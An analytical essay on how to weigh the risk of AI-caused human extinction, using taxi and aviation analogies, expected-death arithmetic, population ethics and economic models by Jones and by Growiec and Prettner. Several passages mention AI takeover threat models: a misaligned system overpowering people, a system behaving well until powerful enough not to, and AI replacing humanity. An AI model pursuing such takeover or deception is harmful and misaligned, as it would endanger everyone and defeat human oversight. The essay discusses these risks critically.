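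*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a gamble with a much smaller reward. You are in a taxi with two members of your family when a bridge lifts to let a ship through. The annoyed driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5.

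Häggström concedes three differences between the driver's case and Altman's, but thinks each gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint. The passengers know the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the odds for a new AI model. Both the possible benefit and the possible loss are vastly larger with AI. The driver also asks the passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives are at stake.

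The lack of permission plausibly counts against Altman, though how anyone could get consent from eight billion people is a separate problem. The lack of known odds also counts against him if developers have to show that a product is safe before they release it, as Häggström believes. Someone who thinks critics have to prove the danger would count the unknown odds in Altman's favor.

The size of the stakes may not matter to the comparison, because more passengers means more people who benefit as well as more people in danger. Someone with 40 years left to live who accepts a 1 percent risk of death loses 0.4 years on average, or nearly five months. In the taxi example they gain five minutes in return, so the expected loss is about 42,000 times the gain. A technology that added five months to the average life would balance the same risk. It is not absurd to hope for that from AI in medicine,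 but it is a lot to expect from a single chatbot release, which is the decision Häggström describes. The calculation also leaves out any loss from human extinction beyond the individual deaths.

### Do AI researchers know what aircraft engineers know?

The news site Warp News objected to the Times essay's comparison of AI researchers with aircraft engineers. It argued that engineers who predict a crash can draw on records of earlier crashes and a well-tested theory of flight, whereas the surveyed researchers had neither and were guessing about a distant future. Shendruk (2026) similarly argued in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent sounds scientific but has no data behind it.

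This objection to the figure is right. Passengers can assume that an aircraft engineer's estimate of 10 percent rests on some calculation or test, and the comparison lends the same credibility to answers that have no such basis. The part about the distant future holds up less well now, because Hubinger was talking about the next ten years and works on the models in question.

The objection weakens the conclusion much less, since not knowing how many rounds a revolver holds doesn't justify pulling the trigger. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) recounts a variant of the plane analogy in which Russell makes this point. He imagines an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers instead of building aircraft. When the regulator asks for safety guarantees, the companies reply that they can't give any because they don't know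 how the birds work. Training AI is more like breeding a bird than designing an aircraft.

In Russell's story, however, the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, so the regulator already knows that they kill. Ignorance about something is alarming only if there is some reason to think it could do great harm. Aircraft can obviously fall, but for AI the reason has to come from the argument that a system with the wrong goals could overpower people. Someone who rejects that argument will not be alarmed that nobody can calculate the odds.

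The first nuclear test, in July 1945, was like a first flight without crash data. Häggström recalls that three physicists studied beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable" in their report. He finds the same tone in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, and said the risks needed more research. The physicists at least had a theory to calculate from, so if Warp News is right that AI researchers lack one, the AI researchers are in a worse position.

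Aviation's safety rules are also hard to copy. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that aviation's failure standard of one in a billion came from expert consensus, and that AI used in emergency response or urgent medical decisions has no accident record from which to derive an equivalent. Smaller AI accidents may supply part of that record. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the chance at 62 percent that, by the end of 2050, some AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. But such accidents would reveal little about a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so.

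Warp News also pointed out that the respondents gave sizeable odds to an extremely good outcome. The question about boarding mentions only the crash, and a passenger would have reason to reconsider if the same flight might also lead to a world without cancer. But this point is hard to reconcile with the complaint about missing data. If the respondents were only guessing about the distant future, their estimates of a good outcome are no more reliable than their estimates of a bad one.

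### Five Dreamliners a day

Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, asks readers to imagine five of Boeing's long-haul Dreamliners crashing every day, rather than a single doomed flight. He writes that Australians currently face this level of risk from AI. He chose aviation because most Australians in his survey wanted AI to be at least as safe as flying.

He starts from about 150 deaths a year in commercial aviation. This agrees with his figure of 1 in 30 million per flight. In an item from MIT News, Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor, says that 12 million people board planes on an average day. That makes about 4.4 billion boardings a year, and a 1 in 30 million risk on each gives 146 deaths. Noetel then says that expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times higher:

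150 × 4,000 = 600,000 expected deaths a year, or about 1,640 a day

That would fill five Dreamliners with about 330 people each. He attributes a higher multiple, 30,000, to AI experts, which would mean 4.5 million deaths a year, or 37 Dreamliners a day.

The origin of the 4,000 is less clear. In his article, Noetel cites a 2 to 12 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100 but doesn't define catastrophe or show how he got from the percentages to the multiples. The range appears to match the AI results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The table assumes a population of eight billion and spreads the expected deaths evenly over 75 years.

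| Chance by 2100 | Share of humanity killed | Expected deaths per year | Multiple of aviation deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 10 percent | 210,000 | 1,400 |
| 2 percent | 100 percent | 2.1 million | 14,000 |
| 12 percent | 10 percent | 1.3 million | 8,500 |
| 12 percent | 100 percent | 12.8 million | 85,000 |

If a catastrophe killed 30 percent of humanity on average, the multiples would be about 4,300 and 26,000, close to Noetel's. Other assumptions could produce similar numbers, so the match doesn't establish that he used this one. But the multiples depend heavily on how "catastrophe" is defined. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts $100 billion of damage as catastrophic even if nobody dies, and you couldn't convert the probability of a catastrophe without deaths into a number of crashed airliners.

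Expressing a possible disaster as a yearly average can be reasonable. The 150 aviation deaths are also an average, and Barnett notes that no passengers are injured on the overwhelming majority of days. But there are enough flights for that average to be observed in accident records. Noetel's figure for AI is an average over possible futures, and with a 2 percent risk, 98 futures in 100 contain no such catastrophe. Spreading the deaths evenly also assumes that the risk in 2026 is the same as in every later year. Noetel's claim about what Australians "currently face" depends on that assumption, but the danger is more likely to be concentrated in the years after someone builds a system capable of causing the disaster.

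Much of the comparison's persuasive force also comes from its choice of unit. Among eight billion people, 600,000 expected deaths a year is an annual risk of about 1 in 13,000 for each person. By Noetel's own figure for flying, someone would run the same risk by taking six ordinary flights a day, which sounds far less dangerous. Five crashes a day describes the same risk but sounds much worse because it adds up the danger to everyone, and because the reader pictures deaths that have already begun.

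Daily crashes would also prompt regulators to act. They grounded Boeing's 737 Max after two crashes, which killed 346 people, and let it fly again only after changes to the aircraft. If five airliners went down in a day, the rest would not take off the next morning. An AI catastrophe might come without a series of smaller losses first, and if it killed everyone, nobody could make the technology safer afterwards.

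## Does a 5 percent risk to eight billion people equal 400 million deaths?

Noetel's crashing airliners rely on a conversion that many people use in this debate. They multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill, and call the result expected deaths. For a 5 percent chance that AI kills everyone, this gives

0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million expected deaths

The 400 million figure, like Noetel's yearly figure, is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Either the disaster kills eight billion people or it doesn't happen, so no outcome has 400 million deaths. Similarly, the expected roll of a fair die is 3.5, even though a die can't land on 3.5.

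An expected death toll is easiest to defend when someone takes many similar risks. A health ministry that funds hundreds of separate programs will save roughly the expected number of lives, because good and bad surprises tend to cancel out. Extinction can happen only once, so no other outcomes can offset it. Treating a 5 percent risk of extinction as equivalent to 400 million deaths is therefore a moral claim about how much a chance of disaster matters.

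### From eight million lives to eight thousand

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who advises the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, applies the conversion to a reduction in risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, that is surely worth doing, because the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

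Gowers's figure requires cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, for example from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. Cutting a 5 percent risk by 0.1 percent of itself would save only 400,000 expected lives. Because he calculates with the difference, he needs to know only how much mathematicians could change the risk, not how large it is, which he is very unsure about. He assumes the 0.1-point cut rather than estimating it.

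Häggström starts from a much smaller probability. If GPT-5 had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He thinks this number deserves very serious weight, but he won't declare the risk morally prohibited based on the calculation alone.

The table converts other probabilities, including the looser of Stuart Russell's two limits on acceptable yearly risk (1 in 100 million) and one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette (16.7 percent). The last column shows how long ordinary causes take to kill the same number of people, at Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day.

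| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Time in which as many people die anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 80 | 41 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 68 minutes |
| 0.1 percent | 8 million | 47 days |
| 1 percent | 80 million | 1.3 years |
| 5 percent | 400 million | 6.4 years |
| 10 percent | 800 million | 12.9 years |
| 16.7 percent | 1.3 billion | 21.5 years |

### The comparison with ordinary deaths

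People who want AI sooner use the last column. At 170,000 a day, about 62 million people die each year. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives almost the same total, 63 million, in its updated figures for 2025. By this count, the 400 million expected deaths from a 5 percent risk of extinction equal nearly six and a half years of ordinary deaths. If AI would end ordinary deaths, delaying it longer than that would lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if the delay removed the whole risk.

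The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted in Merion West, writes more bluntly that AI will make people immortal, so "every month we delay its progress costs 5 million lives". His arithmetic is right, since 62 million deaths a year is about 5.2 million a month. By the same reasoning, a year's delay would break even in expected lives if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points (62 million divided by 8 billion).

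Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, reaches verdicts that fit this rate. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime of diseases and aging that AI might have cured. That number is too high, since about 630 million people die of all causes in ten years at the 2025 rate. The correction doesn't change his verdict, because one percentage point of extinction risk equals only 80 million expected deaths.

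However, the comparison ignores how old people are when they die. Extinction would kill people of every age. Bostrom puts the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive at 40 years, so 400 million expected deaths amount to 16 billion lost years of life. Most people who die in an ordinary year are much older than average. If they lose an average of 10 years each, to pick a round number, ordinary deaths take away 620 million years of life annually, and the 5 percent risk is equivalent to 26 years of ordinary deaths instead of six and a half.

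Optimists can reasonably answer that it would be fair to count each death equally if AI cured aging, because a ninety-year-old who died the day before the cure arrived would lose about as many years as a child who died the same day. But this holds only if the cure is close to complete. If AI got rid of cancer and heart disease but people still aged, the ninety-year-old would gain a few years and the child would gain decades.

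Ordinary deaths also count against delay only if AI would prevent them. If AI prevented half of them, the break-even delay for removing a 5 percent risk would rise to 13 years, and if it prevented a tenth, to 64 years. The benefits would probably come gradually. Bostrom thinks AI systems just short of AGI are unlikely to reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach people all over the world. Superintelligence might speed this up, but Domingos's calculation assumes that it takes no time.

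Finally, ordinary deaths don't stop new people from being born. Ritchie and Mathieu report 132 million births in 2025, more than twice the number of deaths. In the six and a half years it takes for 400 million people to die, about 850 million are born. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how the risks of individual death and extinction affect people's patience, attributes the survival of the species to people dying at different times. Parents can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but nobody can make up for extinction that way.

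### One chance in twenty for everyone, or one person in twenty

A disaster that is certain to kill 5 percent of people, chosen at random, has the same 400 million expected deaths as a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. The case for treating the two as equally bad is that each person faces a 5 percent chance of death either way. Someone who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to prefer one to the other, and if nobody has a reason to prefer either, it is hard to see what could make one worse.

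But almost everyone also cares about other people's survival. If 5 percent of people are certain to die, a person with 100 friends and relatives will lose five of them on average and has less than a 1 percent chance of losing none. If there is instead a 5 percent chance that everyone dies, the same person has a 95 percent chance of losing nobody to the disaster. The risk of extinction is better on this count, and also for people who object to unequal outcomes, because everyone shares the same fate.

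The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for the opposite view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second prevents all later generations from existing.

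The expected loss from extinction is much larger if it includes future people. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. A 5 percent risk of losing them comes to 500 trillion expected lives, more than a million times the 400 million. Even counting only the next 60 years, when about eight billion people will be born at 132 million births a year, would double the expected loss to 800 million. By contrast, if 400 million people died and the rest survived, the population would recover in about six years at its 2025 growth rate.

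Parfit's argument depends on whether people who never exist have lost anything. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist, so it gives no weight to generations that would never be born. An impersonal view also counts possible future people. Choosing between these views changes the expected loss much more than changing the risk from 5 to 10 percent.

Even on a person-affecting view, the end of humanity still matters, because many existing people want humanity to continue. Critics of Bostrom's 2026 paper made this point on the online forum LessWrong. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but pointed out that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the current population. This is decent evidence that voters care less about future people than about themselves, but it isn't evidence that they would be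 indifferent to there being no future people at all, which equating the two disasters requires.

Barnett accepts that losing the whole future would be an astronomical loss, but denies that AI threatens it. An asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, whereas AI systems that killed humanity would presumably survive and might build a civilization. He calls this "a catastrophe of replacement", terrible for the eight billion people alive but not for the long-term future. His argument holds only if the AI systems would be conscious, their existence would be worth having, and it doesn't matter much who inherits the Earth. Barnett defends the first claim but says little about the other two, and people who want their grandchildren to exist are unlikely to accept AI systems as a substitute.

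Häggström, who has considerable sympathy for Parfit's side, now regards the appeal to distant generations as "an impractical detour". He sees no need to argue about people a million years from now if AI might kill everyone by 2030. He is right about how to persuade people, but without future generations the critics lose their best reason for giving extinction more weight than the same number of expected deaths from ordinary causes.

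### The objection to footnote 21

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises average remaining lifespan as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent. A 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have left now. In footnote 21, Bostrom adds that the probability of everyone dying could more generally be "the expected fraction of the human population that dies".

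A critic on LessWrong pointed out that the model therefore also justifies killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live 1,400 years. The critic expects nearly everyone to find this deal morally reprehensible. The gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because it has a 97 percent chance of leaving nobody, while the deal leaves 240 million people who can have descendants. The critic concludes that people who reject the deal should also reject the gamble, unless their motives are purely selfish. The critic is willing to choose the survivors by lot if the deal seems unfair, or to spare whole groups of family and friends if it would split up families.

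Bostrom replied that he hadn't meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model shows only that launching raises life expectancy under its assumptions. It leaves out how the gains are distributed and whether extra years become less valuable as a life gets longer. He added that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the calculated results were the same. Such a lottery would also leave people with very unequal outcomes.

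The critic answered that Bostrom's more elaborate models have the same problem and differ only in the level of risk they treat as acceptable. In one of them, the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work reduces it by 5 percent a year. Under that model, the optimal time to launch is when the risk is still 32 percent, or about 2.5 billion expected deaths.

Bostrom's moral distinction is real, and it undermines a step in the critic's argument. Most people would judge a surgeon who kills one patient in twenty to save the others far more harshly than a surgeon whose operation carries a 5 percent risk of death for each patient. The deal may therefore be horrible because someone deliberately kills people for the benefit of others. In that case the gamble isn't necessarily horrible too, even if it has the worse outcome. But "allowing technological progress to continue" describes a government that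 declines to intervene, not a developer that launches a system it considers dangerous.

To set aside the question of blame, suppose the choice is between a natural disease that will kill 5 percent of people and an asteroid that has a 5 percent chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. The expected number of deaths is the same. Someone who prefers the disease must think extinction is worse than its death toll alone implies, while someone who prefers the asteroid may put more weight on the 95 percent chance that nobody dies. Both preferences are reasonable, but neither person believes that only expected deaths matter.

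Bostrom wrote in the LessWrong discussion that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or say that he endorses it all things considered. He treats it as one part of a more complicated view. The 97 percent figure follows from that part alone, and even a modest concern for humanity's survival would lower it.

### When very small probabilities cause trouble

Multiplying probabilities by lives has absurd results when the probability is tiny and the number of lives is vast. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls a calculation that Bostrom published in 2013. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, Bostrom wrote, is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. The arithmetic works with the estimate of 10^16 future people:

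10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8 = 100 million lives

Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" about the prospect of politicians taking this literally as a guide to policy. One problem is that nobody can tell a probability of 10^-8 from one of 10^-12, though the second makes the expected number of deaths 10,000 times smaller. Another is that if enough future lives are at stake, a far-fetched story could override every ordinary concern, however improbable it is. Häggström compares this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that a slim chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason to believe in God. He notes that some of Bostrom's larger estimates of the future population, which assume that people settle other galaxies or run as software, would turn a 10^-30 chance of extinction into trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks the chance that crossing a street sets off a global catastrophe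 is higher than 10^-30, so anyone who took such numbers seriously could never leave the house.

People encounter events with a 5 percent chance all the time, and they buy insurance and refuse operations because of smaller risks. The calculation also doesn't depend on trillions of future people, since a 5 percent risk to the eight billion alive today already gives 400 million expected deaths. Many estimates of the risk are higher, and Gowers remarks that in some circles a 30 percent chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position. A sceptic can dispute the evidence and argue that the true risk is one in a billion, but that is no reason to ignore a 5 percent risk if the evidence supports it.

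The problem with tiny probabilities can come up again when one person asks what they can do about the risk. If a mathematician's career lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight lives on average, but it would almost certainly make no difference, and nobody could verify the figure. A developer deciding whether to launch a system with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone cannot dismiss the risk on these grounds, because launching it would create the whole 5 percent.

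## How large a reward could justify a few-percent risk of death?

Counting expected deaths leaves out a gamble's possible reward. The Russian roulette analogy can include the reward as a prize for surviving the pull, such as much more money or a much longer life. How good would the prize have to be for a reasonable person to accept a 5 percent chance of death?

### The price of a small risk

People accept small risks of death for money all the time, and economists use these choices to put a price on risk. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the job for $1,000 more in pay. On average one of them dies, and together they receive $10 million. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life:

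value of a statistical life = payment ÷ added risk = $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million

It is only an exchange rate between small sums and small risks. No worker has agreed to die for $10 million.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) starts from the same $10 million in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper unrelated to Harris and Raskin's talk of the same name. He divides it by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person in the United States is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. Most of the thresholds below depend on this ratio.

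Multiplying a risk of death by a fixed value per life seems unreliable even when the risk is 1 percent. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that at $10 million per life, each American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk, which is more than the country's annual output per person. At the same rate, each person should be willing to pay $500,000 to avoid a 5 percent risk and $10 million to avoid certain death, though very few people have $10 million.

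Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, give the example of a community living near a toxic waste dump. The community might pay $1 million to remove a risk expected to cause 0.1 deaths. If a single resident faced that whole one-in-ten risk, the resident would hardly pay $1 million, because each dollar becomes harder to give up as the money runs out. They add that the effect reverses when people are paid to bear a risk. Someone who takes on a large risk wants more money per unit of risk than someone who takes on a small one, because each extra dollar is worth less than the last. A roulette player who plays for a prize is being paid to take a large risk, so scaling up the price of small risks will make the prize look more adequate than it is.

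### One bullet or one of four

Economists credit Richard Zeckhauser, a co-author of that paper, with a puzzle about large risks. Someone forces you to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver but lets you pay to remove one bullet first. Would you pay more if the gun holds one bullet or if it holds four?

Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet. Pratt and Zeckhauser connect this with a known bias, the "certainty effect", which makes a gain in probability seem larger when it takes a risk all the way to zero. They think a rational player should pay more to remove one of four. Let u(w) be the value of being alive with wealth w, and let death have a value of zero however much money the player leaves behind. The most the player should pay is the sum that makes the safer game no better than the original one. If x is that sum for the only bullet and y for one of four, then

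u(w − x) = 5/6 × u(w)

3/6 × u(w − y) = 2/6 × u(w), so u(w − y) = 4/6 × u(w)

The player is willing to be poorer after paying y than after paying x, so y is larger. Removing one of four bullets raises the chance of survival by half, from 2/6 to 3/6, while removing the only bullet raises it by a fifth, from 5/6 to 1.

*Another Rationality Test* (2011), a post on economist Steven Landsburg's blog The Big Questions, compares what you would pay to remove both of two bullets from a six-chamber gun with what you would pay to remove one of four. Almost everybody would pay more in the first case, but a rational player would pay the same in both. Removing both bullets from the six-chamber gun is equivalent to removing the only bullet from a three-chamber gun. If your captors first toss a coin and execute you on tails, your offer to remove that one bullet shouldn't change, because the money is no use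 to you if they execute you. The coin and the three-chamber gun together give the same odds as a six-chamber gun with four bullets, one of which you can remove.

Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a "dead-anyway" effect, in which the more likely someone is to die whatever they do, the less they value their money and the more of it they will spend on a slightly better chance of survival. A person with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly everything on a slim chance of a cure. The "high-payment" effect reduces what people will spend, because each further dollar matters more to someone who has already spent a lot. In their worked example, someone with a wealth of 50 would pay 15.7, almost a third of it, to cut a 25 percent risk of death to 18.75 percent.

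The dead-anyway effect depends on money being worth less in death than in life. *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Breyer and Felder, 2005) points out that the original explanation assumes that markets for annuities and life insurance don't exist. An annuity stops paying when its owner dies, so it turns money the owner would have left behind into income while they live. Some people, such as a parent whose family depends on their salary, also value money more in death than in life. Neither qualification matters much for extinction, which would leave no heirs and no insurers.

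### The threshold

Economists use the word *utility* for how good an outcome is for someone. As before, set the utility of death at zero. Let u0 be the utility of the player's present life and u1 the utility of life with the prize. With a risk of death p, the gamble is worth taking if

(1 − p) × u1 > u0, which means p < 1 − u0/u1

If the prize makes life twice as good, the player should accept any risk below 50 percent. If it makes life 5 percent better, the threshold is a little under 5 percent.

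Other dangers that the player faces either way do not change the threshold. If the player has a 30 percent chance of dying from something unrelated, both sides of the inequality shrink by 30 percent, so p stays the same. The dead-anyway effect makes people who are likely to die more willing to spend money, but it gives them no reason to accept worse odds in the gamble itself. The threshold changes only if winning also reduces those other dangers.

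The answer depends on how much wealth improves a life. Suppose the prize permanently raises the player's consumption to ten times its present level. Economists use relative risk aversion to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When it is 1, utility follows the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

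Measure consumption c in multiples of its present level. To make a year of life worth six years of consumption, logarithmic utility has to be 6 + ln c, which is 6 today and 8.3 after a tenfold rise:

1 − 6/8.3 = 28 percent

With this function, the player in Zeckhauser's puzzle would give up 63 percent of all future consumption to remove the only bullet and 86 percent to remove one of four.

With a relative risk aversion of 2, utility has to be 7 − 1/c. This is also 6 today but only 6.9 after a tenfold rise:

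1 − 6/6.9 = 13 percent

The value of 7 − 1/c stays below 7 however large c becomes. The first doubling of c adds a half, the next a quarter, and the next an eighth, so the total gain never exceeds 1. Unlimited wealth therefore can't make life more than a sixth better than it is now, and the threshold can't rise above 1 − 6/7, or 14.3 percent. That is less than the risk of one pull in ordinary Russian roulette, so this player should refuse that pull no matter how much money is offered.

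The formula can also give the smallest reward that would justify a given risk. The table compares these results with those of the naive method, which scales up the price of a small risk by adding 6 percent of consumption for every percentage point of risk.

| Risk of death | Consumption needed, scaling up the small-risk price | Consumption needed, logarithmic utility | Consumption needed, risk aversion of 2 |
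|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.06 times present | 1.06 times | 1.06 times |
| 5 percent | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 percent | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 3 times |
| 14 percent | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 43 times |
| 16.7 percent | 2 times | 3.3 times | no amount is enough |

At 1 percent the three methods agree, and at 5 percent they are still close. By 14 percent they have nothing in common.

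The reward needed to justify a few-percent risk of death is smaller than the Russian roulette comparison suggests. A self-interested person on an average American income should accept a 5 percent risk of death for a permanent rise in consumption of 40 or 50 percent. Readers who find that hard to believe may doubt the figure of six, which comes from people's choices about much smaller risks. An economy growing at 2 percent a year would also deliver the same rise in under 20 years without that risk.

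### Longer life as the prize

The cap exists because wealth can only make each year better, and there may be a limit to how good a year can be. A longer life adds more years. If every year counts equally and each is as good as a year now, the threshold depends only on the number of years left before and after:

p < 1 − (years left now) ÷ (years left with the prize)

Doubling a person's remaining years would justify a risk of death of up to 50 percent, however risk-averse the person is about money. Someone with 40 years left should accept a 5 percent risk for about two more years. The acceptable risk approaches 100 percent as the added years increase, which is why Bostrom's simplest model gives 97 percent for a life of 1,400 years.

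The result weakens if later years count for less than earlier ones, either because people discount the distant future or because a very long life becomes repetitive. It also depends on AI delivering the extra years, and two more years for everybody is a much safer assumption than 1,360 more.

### Jones's models

Jones's paper builds these ideas into two models of AI and economic growth. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version in 2024.

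In the simpler model, society chooses how long to run an advanced AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. At first, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so running the AI for another year brings an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so society should start. As people grow richer, their lives become worth more relative to their consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and society should stop.

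How soon that happens depends almost entirely on the utility function. With logarithmic utility, the value of life rises so slowly that society runs the AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, compared with about 18-fold for American income per person since 1870. The total risk of extinction reaches 33 percent, the same as pulling the trigger twice without respinning the cylinder. With a relative risk aversion of 2, society stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility, because the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption and the AI raises consumption by only 10 percent.

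Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent to illustrate the model. The choice matters because the model's verdict changes at about 1.7 percent, and nobody can estimate the danger of AI precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that.

He uses his second model to calculate how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept when it adopts AI, instead of a risk that recurs every year. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, an extreme case that economists call a singularity. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction in each case.

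| Relative risk aversion | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent | 27 percent |

The 7.1 percent is exactly half of the 14.3 percent in the simple example because people who decline the gamble still get richer at 2 percent a year. At the rate Jones discounts the future, this growth gives them half of what infinite wealth would have added.

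With exactly logarithmic utility, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer the bounded functions. He is probably right, since hardly anyone would accept a 1 percent chance of human survival in exchange for more goods, but he is choosing the function based on the answer it gives. A critic of AI who cites the 2 percent or 5 percent thresholds relies partly on that choice.

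Halving the death rate changes the results far more than infinite wealth does. Jones explains that deaths prevented are "in the same units" as deaths from extinction, so they don't lose value the way extra consumption does. His model discounts future years at 1 percent, plus another 1 percent for the ordinary death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, which makes a lifetime of constant consumption worth a third more and by itself justifies a 25 percent risk. So for anyone with a bounded utility function, whether society should accept a risk above about 5 percent depends on whether AI would make people live much longer.

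Giving future years more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. In Jones's model, the threshold for infinite consumption with a risk aversion of 2 then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it approaches zero as the discounting disappears. But if AI also halves the death rate, the threshold jumps to 91 percent. Much of this jump comes from population growth, because the model holds the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. With that growth barely discounted, the future becomes enormously valuable. Jones says the growth isn't essential and offers a version with a constant number of births, where doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

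### A planner who refuses 0.3 percent

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2026) ask nearly the same question and get a much stricter answer. They imagine a benevolent planner who can allow an AI to take over the economy, which would then grow by 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent. If the AI has the wrong goals, everyone dies at once. With a relative risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, the planner accepts this gamble only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent.

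The threshold is less than a sixteenth of Jones's 4.9 percent, even though lower risk aversion (1.5 rather than 2) and faster growth (30 percent rather than 10) should both make their planner accept more risk than his.

Growiec and Prettner reach this result because they assume present life is already very good. They assign zero utility to living at the edge of subsistence. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk aversion of 1.5, this already gives people 99.5 percent of the utility that infinite wealth could provide, so AI could add almost nothing. The same assumption makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones puts it at six.

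| Assumption | Jones | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk aversion | 2 | 1.5 |
| Growth without AI and with it | 2 and 10 percent | 1.75 and 30 percent |
| Total discounting of future years | 2 percent | 3 percent |
| Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | 6 | about 430 |
| Highest acceptable one-off risk | 4.9 percent | 0.28 percent |

If we keep everything else in their model but value a year of life at six years of consumption, the threshold rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent, close to the one-in-six risk of Russian roulette. So the two papers reach different conclusions about AI mainly because they make different assumptions about how much better life could get.

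On this point the evidence favors Jones. If a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption, workers would demand about 4 percent more consumption for the rest of their lives before accepting a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. The wages that produced the $10 million figure imply that they demand less than a tenth of a percent. But valuing a year of life at six years of consumption also causes problems outside rich countries. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's function gives a utility of zero to anyone who consumes a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, and implies that life below that level is worse than death. Hundreds of millions of people live on less, and they plainly don't consider their lives worse than death.

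With logarithmic utility, which means a risk aversion of 1, the gap between the papers largely closes, and Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a risk of up to 45 percent. They regard this as unrealistic because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1, though they admit that using such estimates to judge extinction is "uncharted territory". The estimates come from how people save, work and invest, not from choices about human extinction.

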